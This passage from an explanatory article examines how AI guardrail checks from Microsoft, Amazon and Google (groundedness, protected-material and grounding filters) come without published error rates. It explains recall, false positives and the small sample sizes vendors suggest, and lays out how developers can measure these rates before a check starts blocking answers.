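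The limits are product rules and have no fixed legal meaning. A review that quotes 12 words of a song may be lawful, while a shorter extract could infringe copyright if it takes an important part of a short work. Yet Microsoft described a positive result as "Copyright Violation" when it announced the feature.

### The missing error rates

The documentation for these live checks explains how to set them up, but says little about how often they are wrong:

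| Live check | Error rates in the documentation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, groundedness | None |
| Microsoft, protected material | None |
| Amazon, contextual grounding | None |
| Google, grounding | None |

In July 2024, Amazon Web Services said that its guardrails filter "over 75%" of hallucinated responses in summaries and in answers based on retrieved documents. This is a claim about recall, so it doesn't cover how many good answers would be blocked. When hallucinations are rare, the guardrails can block more good answers than bad ones.

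A more recent product page, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for a check that uses formal logic to test answers against a set of rules. It gives no figure for contextual grounding, which is a separate check, and doesn't describe a check for copied text.

Companies may be silent about accuracy partly because any single figure would mislead. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* says of its filters for hate, violence and similar content that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy", and tells customers to measure false positives and false negatives on their own data. That is sound advice, but companies could still publish results on a named test set, as Datadog does. The note suggests starting with 50 examples per category, which is enough to find serious faults but not to approve a check that will block answers. A check that flagged none of 50 acceptable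 answers could still flag almost 6% of acceptable answers in use.

Developers can collect the missing figures before they block anything. Amazon's check has a setting that records its verdicts without changing the answers. A developer could run it that way on real traffic, have people label a random sample of flagged and passed answers, and then choose a threshold. Once the check starts blocking, the developer should keep storing the withheld answers so that people can find out how many were good.
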